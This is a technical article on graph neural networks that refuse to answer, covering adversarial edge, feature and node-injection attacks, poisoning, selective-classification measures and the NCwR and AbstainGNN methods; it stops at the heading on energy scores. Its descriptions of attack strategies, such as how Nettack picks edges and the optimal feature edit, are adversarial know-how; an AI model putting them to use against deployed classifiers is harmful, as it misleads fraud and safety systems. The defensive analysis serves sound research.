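# Graph neural networks that refuse to answer on adversarial graphs, and why refusal may not be enough

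## Graph neural networks, adversarial graphs and what it means to refuse

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can a bank's record of accounts and the payments between them. An ordinary GNN gives an answer for every graph it receives, including graphs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. For example, a fraudster might set up payments to a few dozen reliable customers in order to look like one of them.

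Refusal is one proposed safeguard, in which the model gives no prediction when an input looks unreliable, unfamiliar or manipulated, and the case goes to a person or a slower check. Researchers also call this abstention or rejection, and they call the part of the model that decides whether to answer a reject option. How much refusal helps depends on what the attacker knows and can change, and on how much a missing answer harms the people who wanted one.

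### Message passing

Every node has a list of numbers called its features. In Cora, a citation network used as a standard test case, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers, and an edge means that one paper cites another. A paper's features record which words from a fixed list occur in it. The GNN's task is to sort the papers into seven subject areas.

It does so in rounds of message passing. Let $h_v^{(l)}$ be the vector that the network holds for node $v$ after $l$ rounds; at the start this is just the node's features. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, builds one round out of three functions, which combine into

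$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big\{\text{MSG}(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}, e_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge. MSG turns each neighbour's vector into a message. AGGREGATE combines the messages regardless of order, typically by taking their sum, mean or maximum. UPDATE merges the result with the node's own vector. The same three functions apply to every node, and training sets their weights. After $L$ rounds, a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within $L$ steps of it.

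The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the most widely used type of graph neural network and the usual target in attack experiments. It aggregates a node $v$'s neighbours by weighted average, giving neighbour $u$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of edges plus one. A neighbour with few edges therefore has more influence than a well-connected one, which attackers can exploit.

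In node classification, there is usually one large graph, and after the last round the network predicts each node's label from that node's final vector. In graph classification, each input is a whole graph, such as a molecule, and the network combines all the final node vectors into one (the "readout") before predicting a single label. A model can therefore refuse to label either a single node or a whole graph, depending on the task. On Cora, it can withhold the label of one suspicious paper and still label the papers around it, even though the same false edge may have affected their vectors too. For a molecule, it can only give or withhold the one label for the whole graph.

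### Adversarial graphs

An adversarial graph is an input graph that someone has altered, or generated from scratch, to make a model fail or leak information. Research on such attacks against GNNs dates from 2018. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81% to about 71% by deleting one well-chosen edge near each target paper. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) found that Nettack, an attack that edits both edges and features, reduced the share of target papers that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%.

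That last figure should be read alongside the attack's budget, which is the number or size of the changes an attacker may make. Nettack had $d+2$ changes for a target with $d$ neighbours, enough to give the target more new neighbours than it started with. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reran Nettack and six other attacks with budgets of one to five changes. On Cora, a single change by Nettack flipped a GCN's predictions for about 30% of the targets. The paper also criticises how most earlier tests picked targets (the ten nodes the model classifies most confidently, the ten it classifies least confidently, and twenty at random), because this can leave out nodes with many neighbours. On the best-connected nodes, even undefended models erred in only 5% to 28% of cases. GNNs are therefore fragile, but less uniformly than the early numbers suggest,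 and nodes with few neighbours are the most vulnerable. All these figures come from models that always answer, so they measure how easily an attacker causes an error but not how a refusing model would divide the same cases between errors and refusals.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, sort alterations by whether the attacker changes edges, features or nodes. Edges have had the most attention. An attacker can add or remove them, and where they do so matters a great deal. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, reports that Nettack tends to attach its target to nodes with few edges and dissimilar features. Connecting to nodes with few edges fits the GCN's weighting. Dissimilar features work because GNNs learn to treat neighbours as alike, so an unlike neighbour is misleading evidence.

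Feature edits leave every edge in place: the fraudster changes the account's own details, or those of accounts nearby. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out the most damaging edit for a simplified GCN, one without its nonlinear functions. Suppose that the squared changes to all features may add up to at most $\gamma$. The best attack is then

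$$\Delta X^\star = \sqrt{\gamma}\; v\, w^\top,$$

where $v$ is a vector with one entry per node and $w$ a vector with one entry per feature. The graph alone fixes $v$: each node's entry is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, with $d$ as in the GCN's weights, so well-connected nodes get the larger edits. The model's weights alone fix $w$, the direction of the edit, which is the same for every node. Defences lag behind here. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, a 2026 work, describes far less work on feature attacks than on altered edges.

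An attacker who controls no existing node can inject new nodes and link them to existing ones, as a spammer does by opening accounts. In one experiment that Günnemann cites, adding 1% more nodes to the training graph lowered accuracy by up to 7 percentage points without changing any edges between the original nodes.

Unlike a modified graph, a generated graph has no original. The attacker builds the whole input, perhaps to query a model thousands of times and train a copy on its answers. A budget for changes means little, since there is no clean graph to count them from. There are also no traces of tampering to find, so a detector can at most flag the graph as unlike those the model normally receives.

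An altered graph counts as adversarial only if the right answer stays the same. Adding enough bonds to a molecule makes it a different molecule, and a model is then right to change its answer. Dai and colleagues made this condition checkable with an artificial task in which the network counts the separate pieces of a graph (one, two or three). On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, an attack that used only the model's outputs cut the accuracy of a two-round network from 93% to 40%, while the true count never changed. The accuracy of a five-round network fell much less, from 99% to 86%.

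Real data offers no such check, so researchers limit the attacker to changes that look harmless. The simplest limit is a count. For a graph with edge table $A$ (an entry is 1 where two nodes share an edge and 0 elsewhere) and feature table $X$, both made of zeros and ones, Nettack requires

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u,i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| \le \Delta,$$

where $A'$ and $X'$ are the altered tables and $\Delta$ is the budget. It also requires the altered graph to keep roughly the original distribution of degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges) and to avoid implausible combinations of words. Without the second rule, Nettack added words like "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models, where the word had never occurred. With it, the additions were words the field does use. This bears directly on refusal. An attacker who respects such limits has already removed some of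 the oddities that a detector might have picked up.

The attacker can also make changes only at other nodes and let message passing carry the effect to the target. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack. It is weaker than a direct attack. On Cora, the GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly, compared with 1% when Nettack could alter the target directly. But it may be the only attack available to a fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts near the target.

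### When the attack happens, and what the attacker can see

A test-time attack, also called an evasion attack, alters the input to a trained model without changing its weights. A poisoning attack alters the training data before the model learns from it. In node classification the two overlap, because the unlabeled nodes are usually already in the training graph. Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural case for this task.

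The distinction matters for refusal because the damage ends up in different places. In a 2019 experiment by Zügner and Günnemann, changing 5% of the edges before training lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points. Weights trained on the poisoned data did badly even on the clean graph, while weights trained on clean data lost almost no accuracy on the altered graph. The damage was therefore in the weights, so a rule that inspects inputs at test time could pass a clean graph to a spoiled model. If the model's owner also used the poisoned data to choose the threshold for refusing, that threshold is suspect as well.

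Attackers also differ in what they can access. A white-box attacker has the weights, the training data and the gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. A black-box attacker can only submit graphs and see the output, which may be a label with a confidence score or just a label. A grey-box attacker has the training data but not the weights, and trains a substitute model to attack in place of the real one, as in Nettack.

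Keeping a model's details secret protects it less than one might hope. In the single-edge test of Dai and colleagues on Cora, the white-box attack left the GCN at 71.3% accuracy, and an attack that saw only labels left it at 71.2%. Trying every allowed deletion gave 70.7%, so knowing more about the model could have helped the attacker only slightly. The feature attack of Mafi and colleagues, on graphs whose features are continuous numbers, kept 97% to 104% of its effect when they applied it unchanged to four other GNN designs. Knowing the model is also separate from knowing the defence. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence under test is called adaptive, and any other is called fixed. A model that refuses also lets a black-box attacker observe which graphs get no answer.

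### Refusal as a pair of functions

Reject options are much older than GNNs. Researchers studied them as early as 1970, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues recount in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, carried the idea over to deep networks and described a refusing model as a pair $(f, g)$:

$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \theta,\\ \text{no output} & \text{if } g(x) < \theta.\end{cases}$$

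The function $f$ is an ordinary classifier, $g$ is a score for how far to trust it on input $x$, and $\theta$ is a threshold. (In their notation, $g$ is the resulting yes or no, and the score has another letter.) The choice of $g$ that takes the least computation is the highest class probability that $f$ produces. A separate detector's score can also serve as $g$, with its sign reversed so that a suspicious graph gets a low $g$. The network can also learn during training when to refuse. *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* (Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) does this for classifying nodes, and *AbstainGNN* (2026) does it for whole graphs.

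Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish refusing because the input lies close to the border between two classes (ambiguity rejection) from refusing because it is unlike anything in the training data (novelty rejection). A score designed to detect one can miss the other. For example, an unusual graph may lie far from any border, and the classifier will then label it with high confidence.

Four numbers describe how a refusing model does. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, $\phi = P(g(x) \ge \theta)$. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs alone:

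$$R = \frac{P\big(f(x) \ne y \ \text{and}\ g(x) \ge \theta\big)}{\phi},$$

with $y$ the right label. Neither means much without the other. A model that refuses everything never errs, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk is zero divided by zero. In practice one fixes either number and optimises the other, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as two separate problems. Geifman and El-Yaniv fixed the risk. Their image classifier had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered everything. With the threshold set for an error rate of at most 1%, it erred on 0.92% of the test images it answered, and it answered 79% of them. Nobody was attacking it, and the guarantee they prove assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker breaks that assumption on purpose, so coverage and selective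 risk on clean graphs do not carry over to attacked ones.

The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the model refuses, $P(g(x) < \theta \mid x \text{ clean})$. On purely clean data, it equals one minus the coverage. It is a slightly harsh measure because it also counts refusals of clean inputs that the classifier would have misclassified.

The last number, AUC, measures how well a detector separates attacked inputs from clean ones without requiring a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three clean graphs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for suspicion and two attacked graphs score 0.3 and 0.9, the attacked graph scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Bahi gives the same quantity as the area under the curve that plots the share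 of attacks caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves.

A detector with a good AUC can still be unusable when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 graphs in 10,000 are adversarial, and a detector catches nine of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. It also refuses about 500 clean graphs, so only about one in 56 refused graphs is an attack.

### Refusing, resisting and repairing

Most defences for GNNs try to answer correctly despite an attack rather than refuse. Some resist the attack through the model's training or design. Others repair the graph before classifying. Günnemann describes examples of both. One extreme neighbour can move a mean, sum or maximum arbitrarily far, so one way to resist is to aggregate with something closer to a median. One way to repair is to delete edges between nodes whose features have little in common. These defences succeed only if the final answer is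 right, whereas a refusing defence can also succeed by giving no answer, which is easier to achieve but less useful.

Suppose, for example, that a node has a score of 1 and its two neighbours have scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The model does one round of message passing by averaging the three scores. It takes the sign of the average as the class, and refuses if the average's absolute value is below 0.3. On the clean graph the average is 0.8, and the model correctly answers "positive". If an attacker then connects the node to $k$ new neighbours, each with a score of −1, the average becomes $(2.4 - k)/(3 + k)$.

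| Added edges | Average | Model that always answers | Model that refuses below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | right | right |
| 1 | 0.35 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.08 | right | refuses |
| 3 | −0.1 | wrong | refuses |
| 4 | −0.23 | wrong | refuses |
| 5 | −0.325 | wrong | wrong |

An attacker needs three edges to cause an error when the model cannot refuse, and five when it can. But two edges are enough to force a refusal, and with two edges the plain model still answers correctly. Refusal therefore makes the job easier for an attacker who only wants to stop the model from answering. A stricter threshold strengthens both effects. If the model refuses below 0.5, an error takes eight edges and a refusal takes one.

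The fifth edge is more worrying because it pushes the average out the other side of the uncertain range, after which every further edge makes the model more confident in the wrong class. This $g$ measures ambiguity, and the graph is no longer ambiguous. The neighbourhood itself now looks very odd, with two positive neighbours and five identical negative ones, but that information is lost in the average.

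Using a median instead of an average makes the model more resistant to small attacks. With one added edge the median is 0.7, and with two it is 0.6, so the answer is correct and comfortably above the threshold, whereas the averaging model had started to refuse. With three edges the median drops to −0.2 and the model refuses, and with four it drops to −1. The median model fails more abruptly than the averaging model, and one edge sooner.

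Repair looks best against this attacker. The repairing model first deletes any edge between nodes whose scores differ by more than 1, which removes every added edge, however many there are, and returns the average to 0.8. But if the attacker leaves the edges alone and changes the node's own score from 1 to −1, averaging gives 0.13, and the refusing model rightly declines to answer. The repairing model instead deletes the edges to the node's two genuine neighbours, because their scores are now too far from the node's, and answers "negative" with a score of −1.

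## Reject options trained into the network, and tests on clean data

The averaging model in the last example refused whenever its own score came out too close to zero. Most refusing networks work in much the same way. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number $z_k$ for each of its $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

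The simplest reject option, called softmax response, takes the largest of these values and refuses if it falls below a threshold. It is the most popular of the methods that *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* groups together because they use the classifier's own scores. It needs no retraining, so a more elaborate reject option is only worth using if it performs better.

### Where to put the threshold

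If the softmax values were true probabilities, the threshold would follow from the price of a refusal. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a refusal costs $d$ and a right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs $1 - \max_k p_k$ on average, so the model should refuse when

$$\max_k p_k < 1 - d.$$

If refusals cost a tenth as much as errors, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied reject options in the 1950s. (The rule doesn't strictly need probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) derives a way to apply it with one two-class classifier per class.)

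In practice, softmax values are seldom true probabilities. If a model's average confidence on a group of nodes is 96%, it should get 96% of them right. Image classifiers usually get fewer right than their confidence suggests, whereas GNNs tend to get more right. *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (2021) drew this contrast between GNNs and other networks. In the experiments of *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022), GCNs were under-confident on six of seven datasets. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the under-confidence to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the last layer.

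A threshold of 0.9 borrowed from an image classifier would therefore make a typical GNN refuse too often. On clean data this is easy to fix, because only the ranking of the scores matters, as Geifman and El-Yaniv pointed out in 2017. To answer 80% of inputs, one sorts a held-out set by top softmax value and sets the threshold so that 80% of the set lies above it. Methods that only correct the confidence values often leave the ranking unchanged, so *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) rules them out as a direct way to improve refusals.

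MC-dropout, another way to score confidence, runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the answer varies. It takes far more computation than softmax response and isn't reliably better. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that at 60% coverage the error rate was 10% for softmax response and more than 20% for MC-dropout.

### NCwR with a selection head

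A threshold doesn't change the network, which is still trained to get every input right, including those it will later refuse. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argued that this wastes effort. They imagine an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students must answer five. A student who studied only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studied all ten. Their network therefore learns to answer and to refuse at the same time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it misclassified 0.86% of the images it answered at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for softmax response.

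NCwR, the node classifier of Bhaskar and colleagues, applies the idea to graphs. Its base is a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, where a GCN fixes the weights by counting edges. Two GAT layers produce the class probabilities $f$. In the coverage-based form, called NCwR-Cov, a small extra network (the selection head) also outputs a score $g$ between 0 and 1 for each node. Training minimises

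$$E = \alpha\left[\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(f(h_i), y_i\big)\, g(h_i)}{\phi} + \lambda \max(0,\ c - \phi)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(a(h_i), y_i\big).$$

$h_i$ is the vector for training node $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\phi$ is the average of $g$ over the $n$ training nodes. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class.

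The fraction is a smooth version of selective risk. If the network lowers $g$ on a node with a large loss, that node counts for less in the average. On its own, this term would reward the network for keeping a few very easy nodes and refusing the rest. The squared term prevents that by adding a penalty only when coverage falls below the target $c$. With NCwR's settings of $\lambda = 32$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ and a target of 80%, a coverage of 70% adds 0.16 to the loss.

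The last term belongs to an auxiliary output $a$, which exists only during training and has to classify every node. Geifman and El-Yaniv consider it essential because, without it, the network would focus on part of the training set before learning useful features, and would tend to pick the wrong part.

In *Node Classification With Reject Option*, the journal version of the NCwR work, Kuchipudi, Gayen and colleagues (2025) tested how strong the coverage penalty has to be. With a target of 80% and an unadjusted threshold, coverage was 66% at $\lambda = 4$, 79% at $\lambda = 16$ and 82% at $\lambda = 32$. They therefore adjust the threshold after training so that the desired share of 500 held-out nodes passes. But by the formula in the SelectiveNet paper, 500 independent samples fix the coverage only to within about 6 percentage points, with 95% probability, and nodes that cite one another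 aren't independent.

On Cora, Bhaskar and colleagues trained on 20 papers from each of the seven subjects, tested on 1,000 papers, and averaged over ten runs. A network that answered everything was right 81.65% of the time. At 90% coverage, NCwR-Cov was right on 86.65% of the papers it answered. That rose to 89.12% at 80% coverage and 93.96% at 50%.

At 50% coverage, the model makes about 30 errors per 1,000 papers instead of about 184, but it refuses 500 papers and gets roughly 350 fewer right than the network that answers everything. Most of that loss comes from lowering coverage from 90% to 50%, which avoids about 90 errors but gives up about 310 right answers. A perfect reject option would refuse only the 18% or so of papers that the classifier gets wrong, and would make no errors at 80% coverage.

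The gains on other citation networks were smaller. Accuracy at 50% coverage rose from 70% to 81% on Citeseer, from 77% to 83% on Pubmed and, in the journal version, from 69% to 79% on the much larger ogbn-arxiv. Accuracy on Pubmed was slightly higher at 80% coverage than at 70%, which should not happen if the model refuses the hardest nodes first. But each coverage level has a separately trained model, and results varied by one to three points between runs.

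NCwR-Cov beat softmax response at every coverage level on the three original citation networks, except for a near tie on Pubmed at 60%. The other baseline used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels, and refused whenever the set contained more than one label. It did slightly better than NCwR-Cov at low coverage and worse at high coverage.

It isn't clear whether the selection head is responsible for NCwR's improvement. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* cites a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that networks with trained selection heads refuse better if one ignores the head and thresholds the same network's softmax values. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) builds on that result by using softmax confidence to guide the head during training. If the finding carries over to graphs, NCwR's training may improve the classifier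 while its head adds little or even does harm. The NCwR experiments can't settle this because their softmax baseline is an ordinary GAT, not the network trained with NCwR.

### NCwR with a reject class

The other form, NCwR-Cost, has no selection head. It adds a "reject" class to the $K$ real ones and refuses whenever that class gets the highest probability. No training node carries the label "reject", so the loss has to supply the incentive:

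$$\ell_d = -\log f_y(h) - (1-d)\log f_{K+1}(h).$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards probability on the right class $y$. The second part rewards probability on the reject class $K+1$, more strongly when the penalty for refusing, $d$, is low, and vanishes at $d = 1$. Since all $K+1$ probabilities sum to one, the network can raise its reject output only by taking probability away from the real classes.

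A short calculation shows where the balance falls. Let $q_k$ be the true probability that a given node belongs to class $k$. The outputs that minimise the expected loss are

$$f_k = \frac{q_k}{2-d} \quad\text{for the real classes,}\qquad f_{K+1} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

The reject class has the largest output exactly when every $q_k$ is below $1-d$, which is Chow's rule again. With $d = 0.5$ and true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the outputs are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.07, with 0.33 for rejection, so the model answers. If the top probability falls to 0.45, its output falls to 0.3, below the 0.33 for rejection, and the model refuses.

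A trained network only approximates this minimum, and on Cora it did so poorly. The last column of the table gives the average penalty per paper, counting 1 for an error and $d$ for a refusal.

| Cost of refusing, $d$ | Coverage | Accuracy on answered papers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 95.8% | 0.305 |
| 0.6 | 53.1% | 95.0% | 0.308 |
| 0.7 | 66.3% | 92.8% | 0.283 |
| 0.8 | 83.3% | 90.1% | 0.216 |
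| 0.85 | 90.5% | 87.2% | 0.196 |
| Never refuses | 100% | 81.65% | 0.178 |

The model would have achieved a lower value of the cost it is meant to minimise if it had never refused, whatever the value of $d$. The same holds for every value tested on Citeseer and Pubmed. At $d = 0.5$, the model should refuse a paper only if its best guess is more likely wrong than right. It refused 57% of the papers, but the accuracies in the table imply that an ordinary network would have labelled about 71% of those correctly. The under-confidence of GNNs may partly explain this, since a network that underestimates how likely its answers are to be right will refuse too often.

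Refusal did help when the penalty for refusing, $d$, was low. For a medical dataset on thyroid disease, Bhaskar and colleagues made a graph by linking each patient to the five most similar ones. At $d = 0.05$ the model answered 61% of cases with 96.6% accuracy, for an average penalty of about 0.04, against 0.06 for a version that answered almost everything. They also predicted the outcomes of Indian Supreme Court cases in a graph of citations between judgments. There, refusal at $d = 0.25$ lowered the average penalty from about 0.20 to 0.17. These low values of $d$ are more realistic for medicine and law, where a mistake usually does far more harm than the need for a second look.

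Bhaskar and colleagues rate NCwR-Cost above NCwR-Cov because NCwR-Cov's coverage penalty counts refusals but ignores which nodes are refused. That is true of the penalty, but the selective-risk term pushes the model towards refusing hard nodes. NCwR-Cov also did better in their results outside the citation networks. On the court cases, NCwR-Cov was right 90.6% of the time at 70% coverage, and NCwR-Cost 87.2% of the time at 67%. On the thyroid data, at about 60% coverage, the figures were 99.5% and 96.6%. One possible reason is that a selection head can learn from more than 5,000 labelled court cases, but only 140 labelled papers on Cora.

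Bhaskar and colleagues plotted the network's node vectors in two dimensions and saw that both forms mostly refuse nodes where the classes overlap. Sometimes most of the papers that NCwR-Cov refused came from a couple of subjects, which would inconvenience anyone working in those subjects.

### AbstainGNN, step by step

AbstainGNN, presented at the data mining conference KDD in 2026, can refuse to classify a whole graph. It uses two networks, a classifier $f$ and a refusing function $g$. The classifier has three GCN layers, sums the final node vectors into one vector $h_G$ for the graph $G$, and predicts a class from that. The refusing function is a smaller, single-layer GNN that takes the graph directly as input.

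Training begins with $f$ alone, on ordinary cross-entropy loss. This warm start worked best with 100 passes through the training data. After it, the cross-entropy loss no longer strongly affects the graph vectors, so the next step can rearrange them.

That step pulls together the vectors of graphs that belong to the same class. It adds to the cross-entropy loss a penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_r$,

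$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{icv}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\sum_{G \in I_y} w_G\, \lVert h_G - \mu_y \rVert^2,$$

where $I_y$ is the set of training graphs in class $y$ and $\mu_y$ is the centre of their vectors. The weight $w_G$ is the classifier's top probability for the graph, so graphs that it labels confidently feel a stronger pull. Training works through small batches of graphs, and a centre computed from one batch would be noisy. The method therefore keeps a running centre for each class and moves it halfway towards the batch's centre each time.

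The running centres matter a good deal. *AbstainGNN* reports that on PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs, the full method erred on 12.9% of the graphs it answered at 50% coverage. With centres from single batches, it erred on 17.7%, compared with 14.5% for plain softmax response. Pulling too hard toward the centres also hurts performance because it shrinks the gaps between classes, and the smallest penalty weight tested ($\lambda_r = 0.1$) worked best.

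While $f$ goes through this second stage, $g$ learns to predict whether $f$ is right. For each training graph its target is

$$t_G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f \text{ labels } G \text{ correctly},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and $g$ trains on these targets as an ordinary two-class problem. In use, the model ranks graphs by $g$'s score and refuses those at the bottom. A weakness of this step is that $g$ learns from the same graphs as $f$. A classifier that had memorised its training graphs would be right on all of them and leave $g$ no mistakes to learn from. The team doesn't report how many training errors remain at this stage.

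### The bound behind the method

The penalty on spread within classes comes from a PAC-Bayesian theorem about how well the model does on new graphs. Proofs of such theorems depend on how much random noise one can add to a network's weights before its outputs change noticeably. Weights that tolerate a lot of noise can't depend on fine details of the training graphs, so the network has less room to overfit.

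In this proof the noise goes into the classifier's last layer. That layer multiplies the graph vector $h_G$, so longer vectors turn the same noise into larger changes of output. The proof shifts all vectors so that their average is zero, and then splits their mean squared length into the spread within classes and the spread between class centres. After a separate bound on the spread between centres, what remains is the variance within classes, $V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training graphs, the expected cost on new graphs is at most the training loss (a strict version that also penalises narrow wins) plus

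$$4\sqrt{\frac{u\ln(4u)\left(\dfrac{V}{m^2} + \dfrac{1}{\lVert C\rVert^2}\right) + \ln\dfrac{6n}{\delta}}{n-1}}.$$

Here $m$ reflects the margins by which the model should get its answers right, $C$ is the weight matrix of the last layer, and $u$ is the larger of the graph vector's length and the number of classes. A smaller $V$, wider margins and more training graphs all lower the bound.

The team gives no numerical value for this bound, but the last term under the root sets a minimum. MUTAG, the smallest dataset in the experiments, has about 150 training graphs. At 95% confidence, that term alone contributes 1.03, which is more than the loss from getting every graph wrong. For NCI1, with about 3,300 training graphs, it contributes 0.25 even without the variance. So the bound is a reason to try the penalty on $V$, but we need the experiments to tell whether the penalty works.

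The theorem also doesn't quite describe the model the team built. The proof assumes that $g$'s score never changes faster than $f$'s output probabilities, but in the experiments $g$ is a separate network with its own weights, and nothing in its training enforces this limit.

### AbstainGNN's results

The team compared AbstainGNN with seven other methods on five standard datasets. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%, with five random seeds. The table shows error rates on answered graphs at 50% coverage for three of the methods.

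| Dataset | Test graphs | Softmax response | NCwR-Cost | AbstainGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 223 | 14.5% | about 26% | 12.9% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 38 | 8.4% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 822 | 22.5% | 27.7% | 20.9% |
| IMDB-BINARY (social graphs) | 200 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| COLLAB (social graphs) | 1,000 | 5.4% | 14.1% | 4.0% |

AbstainGNN had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, at every coverage level on every dataset except IMDB-BINARY at 50% coverage, where a method called GraphPPD reached 12.4%. The team reports average relative cuts in selective risk of 4.8% on NCI1, 5.9% on COLLAB, 9.8% on PROTEINS, 15.8% on IMDB-BINARY and 16.8% on MUTAG.

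The larger of these figures are unreliable. The cuts are relative to the best competing method at each coverage level, averaged over nine levels. On MUTAG, most of the average comes from the 30% level, where the model answers about a dozen graphs. The best competitors had an average error rate of 1.7% there, or one mistake across all five runs, and AbstainGNN made none, which counts as a 100% cut. Without that level, the MUTAG average is about 6%. On PROTEINS, more than half of the average cut also comes from a single level, 10%. For IMDB-BINARY, the calculation that reproduces the other four figures gives about 4.5%, not 15.8%. A typical improvement over the best alternative is thus around 5% in relative terms, or about one percentage point of error, which is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

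The comparison may also slightly favour AbstainGNN. *AbstainGNN* tuned its own settings on these datasets but kept the older methods' settings from their original papers, most of which deal with images. It also mentions no separate set of graphs for choosing its settings, so the test graphs may have influenced the choice.

Softmax response did surprisingly well, ranking above NCwR-Cost on four of the five datasets, the reverse of what Bhaskar and colleagues found for single nodes. NCwR was not designed for whole graphs, so this doesn't cleanly refute their finding, but it suggests that a trained reject option can easily end up worse than the simple rule. The results also don't show how much of AbstainGNN's gain comes from $g$ and how much from a better $f$, because nobody ran softmax response on its classifier after the tightening step.

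On NCI1, AbstainGNN had an error rate of 28.4% when it answered 95% of the molecules, and still 20.9% when it answered only the half that $g$ rated most reliable. It would have been right on about 63% of the molecules it refused only at the stricter setting, which make up 45% of the total. That is only moderately better than chance on a two-class problem, so refusing them is sensible. But refusal can only filter out a classifier's less reliable answers. It can't make the classifier produce better ones.

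### What tests on clean data can show

These experiments test refusal directly, but on unaltered graphs. The further experiments on AbstainGNN remove parts of the method, vary its settings, try other designs for $g$, track the variance within classes and time the training. The appendix contains only proofs. None of the AbstainGNN experiments involves an attack or graphs from a different source, although the team cites unknown and unfamiliar graphs as one reason for building a model that can refuse. Neither version of the NCwR work includes attacks.

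The tests measure how well a model refuses hard but ordinary inputs. They barely test novelty rejection, because a random split of one dataset produces many ambiguous inputs but very few that are unlike the training data. On Cora, the test papers are even in the same graph as the training papers and pass messages to them. A model could therefore score perfectly on these tests and still answer confidently on a graph unlike any it has seen.

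Like the risk guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv, the theorem covers only new inputs from the same source as the old ones, so it does not bound the error rate on graphs an attacker chooses, however small $V$ is.

AbstainGNN's clean results may not carry over to attacked graphs for a more specific reason. Its $g$ learns to recognise the mistakes that $f$ makes on normal graphs, and an attack can cause kinds of mistakes that never came up in training. Being a separate network might help, since a change that fools $f$ need not also raise $g$'s score (unless the attacker targets that score too). But $g$ depends heavily on the edges. Replacing it with a network that ignores them raised the error rate at 50% coverage from 13.0% to 21.4% on IMDB-BINARY and from 12.9% to 18.0% on PROTEINS. An attacker who rewires a graph to mislead $f$ therefore also changes the evidence $g$ uses to decide whether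 to refuse.

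## Detectors of unfamiliar or altered graphs, and tests against fixed attacks

A detector scores how unfamiliar or manipulated an input looks, and the model refuses if the score is too high. Unlike AbstainGNN's refusing function, the detector doesn't learn from the classifier's mistakes. Researchers often call unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution", meaning they come from a different source than the training data.

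### From a score to a refusal

To turn a detector into a reject option, the model's owner fits the score on clean data, then scores held-out clean inputs and chooses an acceptable false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold $\tau$ is the value that 5% of the held-out scores exceed. The model then refuses any input that scores above $\tau$.

With 500 held-out nodes, 25 lie above the threshold. Even if the nodes are independent, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

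None of this requires an example of an attack, so a detector may catch new attacks. But the threshold controls only how many clean inputs the model refuses. The share of attacks it refuses depends on how much they raise the score, which the owner can't measure from clean data.

### The energy score

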